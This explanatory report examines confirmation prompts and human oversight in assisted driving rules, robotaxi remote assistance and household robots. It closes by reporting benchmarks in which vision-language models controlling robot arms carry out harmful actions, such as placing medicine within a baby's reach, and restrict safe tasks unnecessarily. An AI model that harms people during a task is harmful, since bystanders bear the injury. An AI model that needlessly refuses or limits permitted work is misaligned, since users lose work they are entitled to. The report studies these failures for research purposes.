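The 01 series also improved the consent prompt. Before a confirmed lane change, the car should now check that the driver has recently looked in the directions the manoeuvre requires. But the rule on final checks became weaker. In the original, the car "shall not" start a confirmed manoeuvre unless these checks succeed, whereas in the 01 series it only has to aim not to. UNECE uses that wording for requirements that a car may not always be able to meet. For system-initiated manoeuvres, "shall not" remains, and the checks include the driver's gaze. On paper, a car must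 therefore check more strictly that the driver has looked if it isn't going to ask for confirmation. This is reasonable, because confirmation is at least some evidence of attention, which the car doesn't have if it never asks.

The amendment removed one confirmation but added another. Cars that start manoeuvres themselves must ask the driver, while parked, to confirm having read and understood the information about the system. They must ask at least once a month, or every three months if they can tell drivers apart, but need not ask a driver again if they can identify that driver as having already answered. People seem very likely to approve this prompt without reading it. But because the car is parked, they have time to read it, and it doesn't interrupt their driving.

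A UN working party endorsed the next version, the "02 series", in January 2026. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it allows cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without explicit confirmation, both on motorways, where drivers may have their hands off the wheel, and on all other roads, including city streets, where they must keep their hands on it.

| Version | Binding from | Lane changes without confirmation |
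|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 September 2024 | No working rules for them |
| 01 series | 26 September 2025 | On motorways, with requests to hold the wheel active |
| 02 series | Adopted June 2026 | Hands-off on motorways, hands-on on all roads |

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The Council of the EU dates the session to 23 to 26 June. If the same six-month period for objections applies, the new version can't become binding before late December 2026. Rules for fully driverless vehicles, adopted at the same session, take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

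### Why regulators agreed, and who objected

UNECE justifies the regulation by saying that these systems make driving more comfortable and reduce the driver's workload, and that existing rules did not cover the newer ones. Tesla similarly justified dropping confirmation by saying that drivers who tried the new version overwhelmingly liked using it on road trips and daily commutes. According to ETSC, carmakers had put considerable pressure on the UN to allow automatic lane changes on every type of road.

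At the January 2026 meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough and whether anyone had evaluated them before changing the rules again, and Norway's representative asked much the same. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the one before. The minutes, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), also record that the working party's chair expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data.

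The task force chair explains why the rules changed so often but doesn't answer the question. An amendment that adds a new use is based on the assumption that drivers supervise the existing uses properly. Evidence about whether they do matters more when the next version removes a request for their approval.

Norway recorded a reservation. Its representative welcomed the stronger requirements for monitoring drivers, but thought that the extra freedom for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. In automated driving, the car performs the whole task, and the driver may be allowed to stop supervising. Under the 02 series, the driver must still supervise, even with hands off the wheel and no decision to make.

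ETSC objects on similar grounds, arguing that people watch less closely as a system becomes more capable, and that a camera can show that a driver is facing the road but not that the driver is thinking about it. It adds that Europe has no central agency that collects data on crashes involving these systems and investigates them, so regulators may not find out if the change does harm. These are good arguments against relying on a passive supervisor, and most apply to hands-off driving even when the car asks before changing lanes. They support confirmation only if answering a prompt keeps drivers' minds on the road better than watching the car does.

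In May the working party backed further amendments to the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), these deal with the tracking of system-initiated manoeuvres, among other things. Such records could supply some of the missing evidence if manufacturers also have to report refusals and cancellations. Counts of completed manoeuvres alone would have the same weakness as Tesla's 2019 figures.

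### Whether confirming makes drivers look

The argument for confirmation is that drivers who have to decide will check the road first, but they can move a turn-signal stalk without looking. BMW's system, in which the driver confirms by glancing at the mirror, and the gaze requirement in the 01 series both link confirmation more closely to checking the road.

The opposing argument is that drivers will soon confirm by reflex. At Tesla's rate of one lane change every seven miles, someone who commutes 30 miles each way on a motorway would answer about eight prompts a day. The students in the app-store experiment saw fewer warnings than that, and their catch rate still fell within three weeks.

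This decline could be slower in driving than in installing apps, because a driver who approves a bad lane change may hear a horn or feel the car brake, whereas nothing bad happened to students who approved a risky app. Unreliable software may also keep drivers attentive. In 2019, testers at Consumer Reports saw the software make so many poor decisions that they could hardly stop paying attention. In the experiment on complacency, people caught far more of a routine's failures when its reliability varied. Confirmation may therefore seem most useful when the software is new and erratic, and lose some of its value as drivers come to rely on it.

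Even so, a prompt that drivers answer by reflex isn't necessarily worse than no prompt. The alternative is a veto window, in which the car changes lanes unless the driver cancels, and drivers can get used to its announcements too. As an invented example, suppose a car proposes 1,000 bad lane changes. In 100 cases the driver is looking elsewhere and does nothing, and in the other 900 the driver catches the mistake 80% of the time. With a consent prompt, 180 bad lane changes go ahead, compared with 280 with a veto window, because the car then also changes lanes in the 100 cases where the driver does nothing.

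| Catch rate among drivers who respond | Bad lane changes with a consent prompt | Bad lane changes with a veto window |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 280 |
| 55% | 405 | 505 |

The consent prompt does better in both rows. It would do worse only if having to answer made drivers less careful than merely being told. If drivers with a veto window still caught 80%, the consent prompt would lose its advantage once drivers using it caught less than about 69%. This could happen if answering became a habit that replaced looking. But people who merely monitor a reliable machine also become less attentive, so there is no good reason to assume that drivers with less to do will stay more alert.

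The example also assumes that a driver who is looking elsewhere does not answer. If a driver reading a phone flicks the stalk just to silence the chime, the safe default no longer applies, and the car can change lanes without the driver having checked the road. The people who borrowed Teslas for a month learned to satisfy the steering-wheel sensor in much the same way. Checking the driver's gaze makes the consent prompt much harder to answer without looking, so it is unfortunate that the 01 series worded this check more loosely for confirmed lane changes than for automatic ones.

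Removing the confirmation prompt doesn't necessarily let drivers watch the road more. A visual prompt draws their eyes to the display, as the Model 3's reminders did, but a car that changes lanes by itself still has to announce the manoeuvre, so removing the prompt only spares the driver from answering. The main benefit is convenience, and the car is also less likely to miss an exit because the driver didn't respond.

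In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates partial automation systems partly on whether the driver must initiate or confirm every automatic lane change. This criterion rewards systems that keep the car in its lane unless the driver acts, but it can't measure how many bad lane changes drivers would refuse.

The choice is harder on city streets, where a car that asked about every turn and lane change would ask much more often than once every seven miles, giving drivers more reason to answer without looking. Mistakes could also do more harm, because the car shares the road with cyclists and pedestrians. Asking only when a parked van blocks the sensors' view, or when a cyclist is close, would spare drivers most of the prompts. But the car would have to detect which of its manoeuvres are risky, and in Consumer Reports' test it sometimes failed to allow for a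 much faster vehicle coming up behind.

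## Robotaxis that ask a remote worker

A robotaxi has no driver to confirm a manoeuvre, so when its software is uncertain, it can send a question to a worker in an office that may be thousands of miles away. The industry calls this remote assistance. It failed in two ways in the winter of 2025–26. In Austin, a car passed a school bus that was picking up students after a worker gave a wrong answer. In San Francisco, so many cars sent requests for help at once that some blocked streets while they waited.

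### What the worker does

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, and his office published their replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, said that when one of its cars meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and then the agent waits for a request from another car.

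The car's software controls the steering and braking, and it can delay or reject the agent's advice, for example if a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path. Tesla's workers can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, but only as a last resort.

Companies differ in what their vehicles do while waiting for an answer. Motional's cars typically stop, send a proposed plan and wait for an agent to approve it or suggest another, so the request is a consent prompt. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car continues to make its own decisions, and Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, so many of those requests are closer to asking for advice than for permission.

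### Who answers, and how fast

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The cars drove more than four million miles a week, which works out to about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November.

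The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report Markey's office wrote about them. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the worker.

| Company | Where the workers are | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
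| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the worker, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad | 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | Not given |

Markey's office treats the longer transmission delay to workers in the Philippines as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo says its cars receive an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, so an extra tenth of a second in transmission makes little difference. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second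 and 67 metres in five seconds.

The office's concern about driving licences is more substantial. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine licence. The other companies require an American licence, except for a few Motional workers who can't get one because of a disability. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on local road rules and recertifies all agents every six months. This may be enough, but the letters don't include error rates for agents in either country.

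All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its software drives. But the number matters for judging the agents, because a 1% error rate would produce ten wrong answers a week if there were 1,000 weekly requests and 10,000 if there were a million.

Waymo already uses recordings of real events for training, and it could measure these errors by mixing such recordings into agents' ordinary work. It checks samples of that work and measures correctness and handling time, but its letter gives no results.

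### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened next:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
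2. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody crashed, but the car had been doing what Texas law required until the remote worker's one-word answer caused it to stop complying.

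A prompt usually prevents harm by stopping a machine that would otherwise act. Here the car was already waiting, so if it would have kept waiting without an answer, the prompt could not make the children any safer. Its only possible benefit was to end a needless wait if the bus had not been loading.

Suppose a fleet's cars stop 1,000 times for what may be a loading school bus, and 900 of them are. If agents always answer correctly, asking avoids 100 needless waits. If they wrongly say "no" to 1% of the loading buses, nine cars will pass one illegally. Requiring two agents to agree before a car moves would reduce this to about one illegal pass in 10,000 loading buses if their mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake. It is safer for the car to wait until its own sensors detect that the arms have folded or the bus has left, even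 if it sometimes waits behind a parked bus longer than necessary.

The wording of the question could also lead to mistakes. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one but its signals were off. The question also included no warning that the car would drive past the bus if the agent said no, although the agent's screen may have made this clear. "May I pass this school bus?" would have made the consequence clear, and the agent could have answered "Are the stop arms out?" by checking a single visible fact.

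All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The doubt is justified where the advice is about something the car can't determine for itself. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, but the Austin car had asked about the signals because its software was unsure about them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. It could presumably still have stopped for a child it detected, but a child stepping out from in front of a bus may leave very little time to brake.

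### What is known about the cause

The NTSB has not established why the agent said no. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

The possible explanations for the agent's mistake are all guesses. The agent may have misread the picture, received a poor one or misunderstood the question. Four other vehicles had driven past the bus by then, which could have made the bus look as if it wasn't loading. Agents may also hurry if their employer measures handling time. And if cars resolve most requests themselves, agents may come to feel that their answers seldom matter, much as Therac-25 operators learned that most malfunctions were harmless.

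Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent worked in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds is also unlikely to explain it, because the stop arms were still out when the car started moving again.

### Other cars that passed school buses

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months, but there is no evidence that agents were involved in the earlier cases. In its filing for a recall of 3,067 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo blames its software. Most cars received a new release in mid-September 2025 that changed how they predicted the movements of other road users. The software could now determine that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and drive it on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12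 traffic citations to this behaviour.

The filing doesn't mention remote agents. A car may still have asked one, but the fault Waymo describes could have happened without an agent giving a wrong answer. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and formally reported the recall on 10 December.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. In one of these, on 25 March, a Waymo passed another Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). NTSB has described an agent's answer only for the 12 January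 incident, so agents could have contributed to many of the later incidents or to just that one.

This history makes it harder to tell how remote assistance affects school bus safety. If the software sometimes drives past buses by mistake, a competent agent could prevent some of those mistakes, provided the car requests help before it moves. But the software may have high confidence in a wrong decision to clear the road, in which case it would not request help.

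Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. Human drivers break the same law, as Education Week (2026) notes from security videos, and five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But a count of violations doesn't settle which is safer, because safety depends most on whether the car would stop for a child.

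### Too many questions in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers swerved around them. One resident counted five at the traffic light outside his home.

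Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Outside experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection.

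Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

Stopping to wait for an answer was the safe default in Austin, but in San Francisco it did harm because cars waited in traffic lanes and intersections. Such harm could occur even if the agents never gave a wrong answer.

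### How a queue gets out of hand

Waits can build up quickly. In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 robotaxis share 40 agents, each answer takes 30 seconds, and a car stops until it gets one. Each agent can answer two requests a minute, so together the 40 agents can answer 80 a minute.

On an ordinary evening, each moving car requests help about once every 31 minutes, for a total of 32 requests a minute. On average, 16 agents are busy and 24 are free. If the cars need help independently, the request rate stays fairly steady, and the agents can easily handle even an unusual minute with 50 requests. By a standard queueing formula, only about one request in three million would have to wait for a free agent.

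Then the power fails, and each moving car sends a request every five minutes. The agents now receive 200 requests a minute but can still clear only 80, so the backlog at first grows by 120 a minute. About 200 cars are stopped after two minutes, and more than 500 after ten. The growth slows because a waiting car can't send another request, and the number of stopped cars levels off at about 600 of the 1,000. Each request then takes seven and a half minutes to resolve.

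| During the blackout | Cars standing still | Time to resolve a question |
|---|---|---|
| 40 agents | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 80 agents | 200 | 1.25 minutes |
| 40 agents, cars ask half as often | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 40 agents, cars ask 70% less often | About 30 | About 0.5 minutes |

Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because a single event, such as a blackout, can make many cars request help at once. When cars need help for unrelated reasons, a larger fleet makes total demand more predictable, so a company can safely operate with fewer agents per car. When a blackout affects every car, a larger fleet only adds simultaneous requests. A six-hour blackout once a year would raise the yearly average in this example only from 32 requests a minute to about 32.1, but clearing the queue would take more than 100 agents.

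Keeping 100 agents on duty all year when 16 are usually busy would be expensive. Most extra staff called in during an emergency would arrive too late, because in the example more than half the cars are stationary within ten minutes. Taking cars off the road early also shortens the queue, which is why Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began. He called the event an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

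Delays also depend on the order in which agents answer requests. In a first-come, first-served queue, a car blocking an intersection waits behind one that stopped earlier at the kerb. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor sorting and assignment of requests may have made the delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would have. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have to free particular cars first. If each request goes to whichever agent is free, nobody may notice that answering one would release several cars.

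### Letting the cars decide

Waymo decided to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It said it had introduced the requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It planned to give the cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

In the queueing example, the most effective change is to have cars settle more of their own questions. If they settle 70%, the backlog nearly disappears, while doubling the number of agents still leaves 200 cars stationary. Many of the questions may also have been unnecessary, since a dark signal is easy to interpret once the car has data showing that the whole district has lost power.

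However, the 7,000 crossings don't prove that the cars can do without confirmation, because Waymo hasn't said how many crossings followed an agent's approval or how often agents told a car to wait. If agents approved every request, the prompts were probably useless. If they stopped one car in fifty from pulling out in front of someone, removing the prompts would reduce traffic jams but cause collisions. Waymo could find out, because it logs every exchange between an agent and a car.

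Smith objects to the stopping itself. Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4, which means they can reach a safe state without human help. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system still depends on a person to take over. By this standard, Waymo's cars need to ask less often and, when they do ask, wait somewhere better, such as the side of the road before the intersection.

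Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. An earthquake would be harder to handle because it could cut the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, leaving the cars without answers however many agents were on duty. It could also damage roads in ways that a car instructed to be decisive might misjudge.

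### Rules for remote workers

In March 2026, Senator Markey's office found that no federal standards governed remote assistance. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In its report, his office argues that remote workers should generally hold a US driving licence and that companies should have to meet clear safety benchmarks before expanding further.

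Some requirements already applied. Zoox told Markey that its training follows rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and that its federal exemption to demonstrate its robotaxis on public roads comes with training and reporting requirements. A voluntary industry standard from 2023 defines remote assistance as advice and excludes remote driving. In 2025, Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit it against this standard. The auditors spent several days at one of its centres and confirmed that its policies and practices complied. By Waymo's account, the audit covered training and working practices, which is useful but doesn't show how often agents are wrong.

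A licence requirement is easy to enforce and might prevent some mistakes about American traffic law. It would not have reduced the backlog in San Francisco, and there is no evidence that it would have changed the answer in Austin. Requiring companies to report their agents' error rates would address the Austin case more directly, especially error rates on questions where a wrong answer makes a stopped car drive past a school bus.

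Smith and fellow legal scholar Matthew Wansley have called for emergency planning for mass outages that allows for lost communications and overwhelmed remote workers. Koopman suggests mock disaster drills with city officials. In a drill, the company could test capacity by leaving all requests from one city's cars unanswered for ten minutes, on a closed course or in simulation, and counting how many cars ended up blocking a lane.

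## Robots that decide for themselves when to ask

Waymo's software decides which questions a car sends to a remote worker. A household robot could likewise act alone when an instruction is clear and ask its owner when it isn't. That would spare the owner most needless prompts, if the robot can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Many experimental robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps. These models can assign high confidence to a wrong plan, so a rule such as "ask if confidence is below 80%" is unreliable by itself. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) showed how to set the cut-off from examples instead, using a method they called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know".

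### How KnowNo chooses between acting and asking

KnowNo goes through four steps each time the robot has to decide what to do next:

1. The language model receives the instruction and a text description of the objects in view. It writes four possible actions, A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
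3. Every option whose confidence reaches a threshold goes into a set.
4. If the set has one member, the robot carries out that action. If it has more, the robot asks the person to choose among them, and the person halts the robot if none is right.

The multiple-choice format makes the options' probabilities comparable because each option is represented by a single letter from A to E. A model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length.

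The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known error rate. The designers collect example tasks and label the correct action in each. They then score each example as one minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means low confidence.

Suppose there are 400 examples (N = 400), and the designers accept that the correct action will be missing from the set in 15% of tasks (ε = 0.15). They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

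⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = ⌈340.85⌉ = 341

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 341st smallest score happens to be 0.72, the threshold is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

This works because the score for a new task of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 400 old scores there are 401 places for the new one, and in 341 of them, or just over 85%, the new score is no higher than the 341st old score. The model's confidence in the correct action is then at least 0.28, so that action is in the set. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model produces a low threshold that lets many options into the set, so the robot asks more often.

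The 85% is an average over all the sets of examples the designers might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a lower figure. Ren and colleagues therefore adjust the calculation so that the 85% guarantee holds for 99% of such sets. With 400 examples, their formula moves the cut-off from the 341st score to about the 357th, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often.

If each step of a five-step task independently had an 85% chance of going right, the whole task would succeed only 44% of the time. To make the 85% apply to the whole task, KnowNo scores each multi-step example by the step where the model was least confident in the correct action.

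### A clear instruction and an unclear one

In the paper's main example, a person tells the robot to place the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The table compares this instruction with a more precise one, using the threshold of 0.28 and invented confidence figures.

| | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
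|---|---|---|
| Confidence in using the plastic bowl | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in using the metal bowl | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Confidence in the other three options together | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Options in the set | Plastic bowl, metal bowl | Plastic bowl |
| What the robot does | Asks which bowl | Puts the plastic bowl in |

A fixed rule to ask whenever confidence is below 50% would have given the same result here. The advantage of the calibrated threshold is that the designers know roughly how often it will fail.

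### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots against two alternatives. One never asked and always chose the option with the highest confidence. The other, Simple Set, added options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passed a chosen level. The researchers tuned Simple Set to plan as successfully as KnowNo in simulation, so that the two would differ mainly in how often they asked.

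| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Robot arm sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |

KnowNo came close to its targets for correct plans, which were 85% in the kitchen and 75% in the sorting task. But it asked in two-thirds of the kitchen tasks and at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. These rates are a poor guide to how often it would ask in an ordinary home, because the researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose.

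In the kitchen, asking 67 questions per hundred tasks raised the number of correct plans from 62 to 87, so more than a third of the questions prevented a wrong plan. When about one question in three reveals a real problem, users have a good reason to keep reading them.

The main effect of using a weaker model is that the robot asks the user more questions. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%.

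In about one kitchen task in nine, the robot chose the right action but failed to carry it out, and KnowNo has no way to ask about such failures. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, call KnowNo's assumption that the robot can always execute the chosen plan unrealistic. Their robot generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, compares these results with the instruction to narrow the options. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct the movement, and learns from the correction.

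In ambiguous situations, this system did 30% better than earlier methods that chose among movements without calibration. It also distinguishes between asking a person a question like "left or right?", which takes a few seconds to answer, and asking them to guide a robot arm, which takes much more effort.

Other researchers try to make the language model less uncertain. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes extra training that rewards a model for producing smaller sets, and reports that the robot then needs help substantially less often. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also lists work that separates ambiguity from difficulty. This distinction is useful for prompts because a robot that is unsure how to open a jar gains nothing by asking which jar the person meant.

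### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the robot is used on the same mix of tasks it was calibrated on. Four hundred examples from an office kitchen don't represent a home with a toddler, where a cup left on a low table matters much more. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples in the user's own home. In their experiments, labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, and few owners would want to repeat that whenever they moved house or had a child.

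The language model also needs an accurate description of the scene. If the camera misses a metal spoon inside the plastic bowl, the model may be confident for the wrong reason.

The error rate is poorly suited to dangerous actions because it counts a misplaced toy and a kitchen fire as one failure each, and a 15% failure rate is acceptable only for the toy. The designers could allow a 1% error rate instead, but the threshold would then be the 397th of the 400 scores, so how often the robot asked about any action would depend on a few of the hardest examples. With 400 examples, the method can't guarantee an error rate below about one in 400. Guaranteeing one in a million would take about a million labelled examples.

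The last assumption is that the person always gives the right answer. Ren and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that later versions could allow for human error.

### When the person picks the wrong option

Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the robot acts alone 400 times and is right in 350 of them. It asks in the other 600, and the options include the right action in 500 of those. If the person always chooses correctly, 850 tasks go right, which is the promised 85%. The second and third rows show the results if people choose as well as the app-store students did at the start and end of their three weeks.

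| Correct choice when the right option is offered | Tasks that go right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 850 |
| 87% | 785 |
| 55% | 625 |

The robot's part works as designed in every row. The designers could try to make up the loss by lowering the threshold, so that the options leave out the right action less often. But the robot would then ask more questions with more options in each, and people might answer a smaller share of them correctly.

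KnowNo's questions have an advantage over most confirmation prompts because the person can't simply answer "yes". They have to choose a bowl, much as drivers using the experimental railway warning had to name the colour of the signal. But if the robot always lists its top-ranked option first, people may learn to tap the first one. In the kitchen test, that habit would have reduced the share of correct plans to 62%, the same as with no help, while the person still answered 67 questions per hundred tasks. Shuffling the options would remove this shortcut.

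There is some direct evidence that people miss errors in a robot's plans when asked to confirm them. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (2026), Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues gave a virtual robot in a simulated home text commands worded like speech. Before carrying out each plan, the robot displayed it and asked, "Is this right?" The four users were all authors of the paper and had practised on ten tasks. They corrected 20% of the plans, but a later check showed that they had missed some errors in cases where they gave a new command while the robot was partway through a plan.

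The paper has no count of these misses, so it gives no catch rate. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the users knew the system well, had no other work to do and saw an error in about one in five plans.

Once a mistake is noticed, the robot must also understand the correction. In the same study, the language model GPT-5 mini correctly interpreted 74% of new commands that followed a successfully completed plan, 50% of those that interrupted a plan that was going well, and 42% of those that followed a failed step partway through. The scoring was strict, since picking up the wrong one of two potatoes counted as an error. Even so, a person correcting a moving robot arm needs a way to stop it that doesn't rely on language.

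### Clear instructions that cause harm

If the person says "Place the metal bowl in the microwave", a language model may assign 95% confidence to one interpretation. KnowNo's set would then contain a single option, and the robot would carry it out without asking. The question about the two bowls prevented a fire only because the person might have meant either one, so a robot needs a separate way to recognise danger.

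Current models can often recognize a safety risk when someone asks them to. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, built 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator, such as one in which a cat sits in the path of a microwave door. They tested twelve vision-language models in two ways on instructions that would cause harm if carried out. In one test, the model only had to answer yes or no to whether following the instruction would be a safety risk. In the other, it controlled a robot arm and could act or refuse, but could not ask a person.

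| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |

In the remaining cases, the model failed at the task or stopped for another reason. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified closing the microwave with the cat there as risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear but closed the door and hit the cat.

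In 49% of the harmful cases across all twelve models, the short notes the models wrote as they worked never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The models did worst when the action looked harmless, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. They caused harm in 61% of these poisoning scenes and refused in 7%. "Harm" here means the simulator reached a dangerous arrangement, so the bottle beside the baby counts even though nobody swallowed anything.

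These failures have little to do with uncertainty about what the person wants, so a better confidence threshold would not prevent them. A more promising approach is to ask a model the yes-or-no question about risk before every action, and to ask the person to confirm whenever the answer is yes. But Chang and colleagues asked this question only about hazardous instructions, so their results don't show how often the models would label safe instructions risky.

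Whether people kept reading the prompts would depend on the false alarm rate. Suppose a household gives its robot 20 instructions a day, one in 1,000 is hazardous, and the check flags 90% of hazardous instructions and 5% of safe ones. The family would then get about one needless prompt a day and a justified one every eight weeks, so fewer than one prompt in 50 would be about a real danger.

### Whether models ask when they should

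*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives models more choices than acting or refusing. The test has 1,632 tasks, each based on a single image or a short sequence of images showing a robot at work. For each task, the model chooses whether to carry on, refuse, ask for missing information or add safety precautions. In the sequences, it can also choose to hand over to a person or try to recover from a failure by itself. Human experts checked the reference answers.

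The table gives results for the image sequences. The last column counts any unnecessary restriction on a safe task, including precautions and refusals as well as questions.

| Model | Asked when information was missing | Handed over when a person was needed | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 91% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 85% | 32% |
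| Qwen3.5-35B | 12% | 9% | 23% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7B) | 3% | 8% | 2% |
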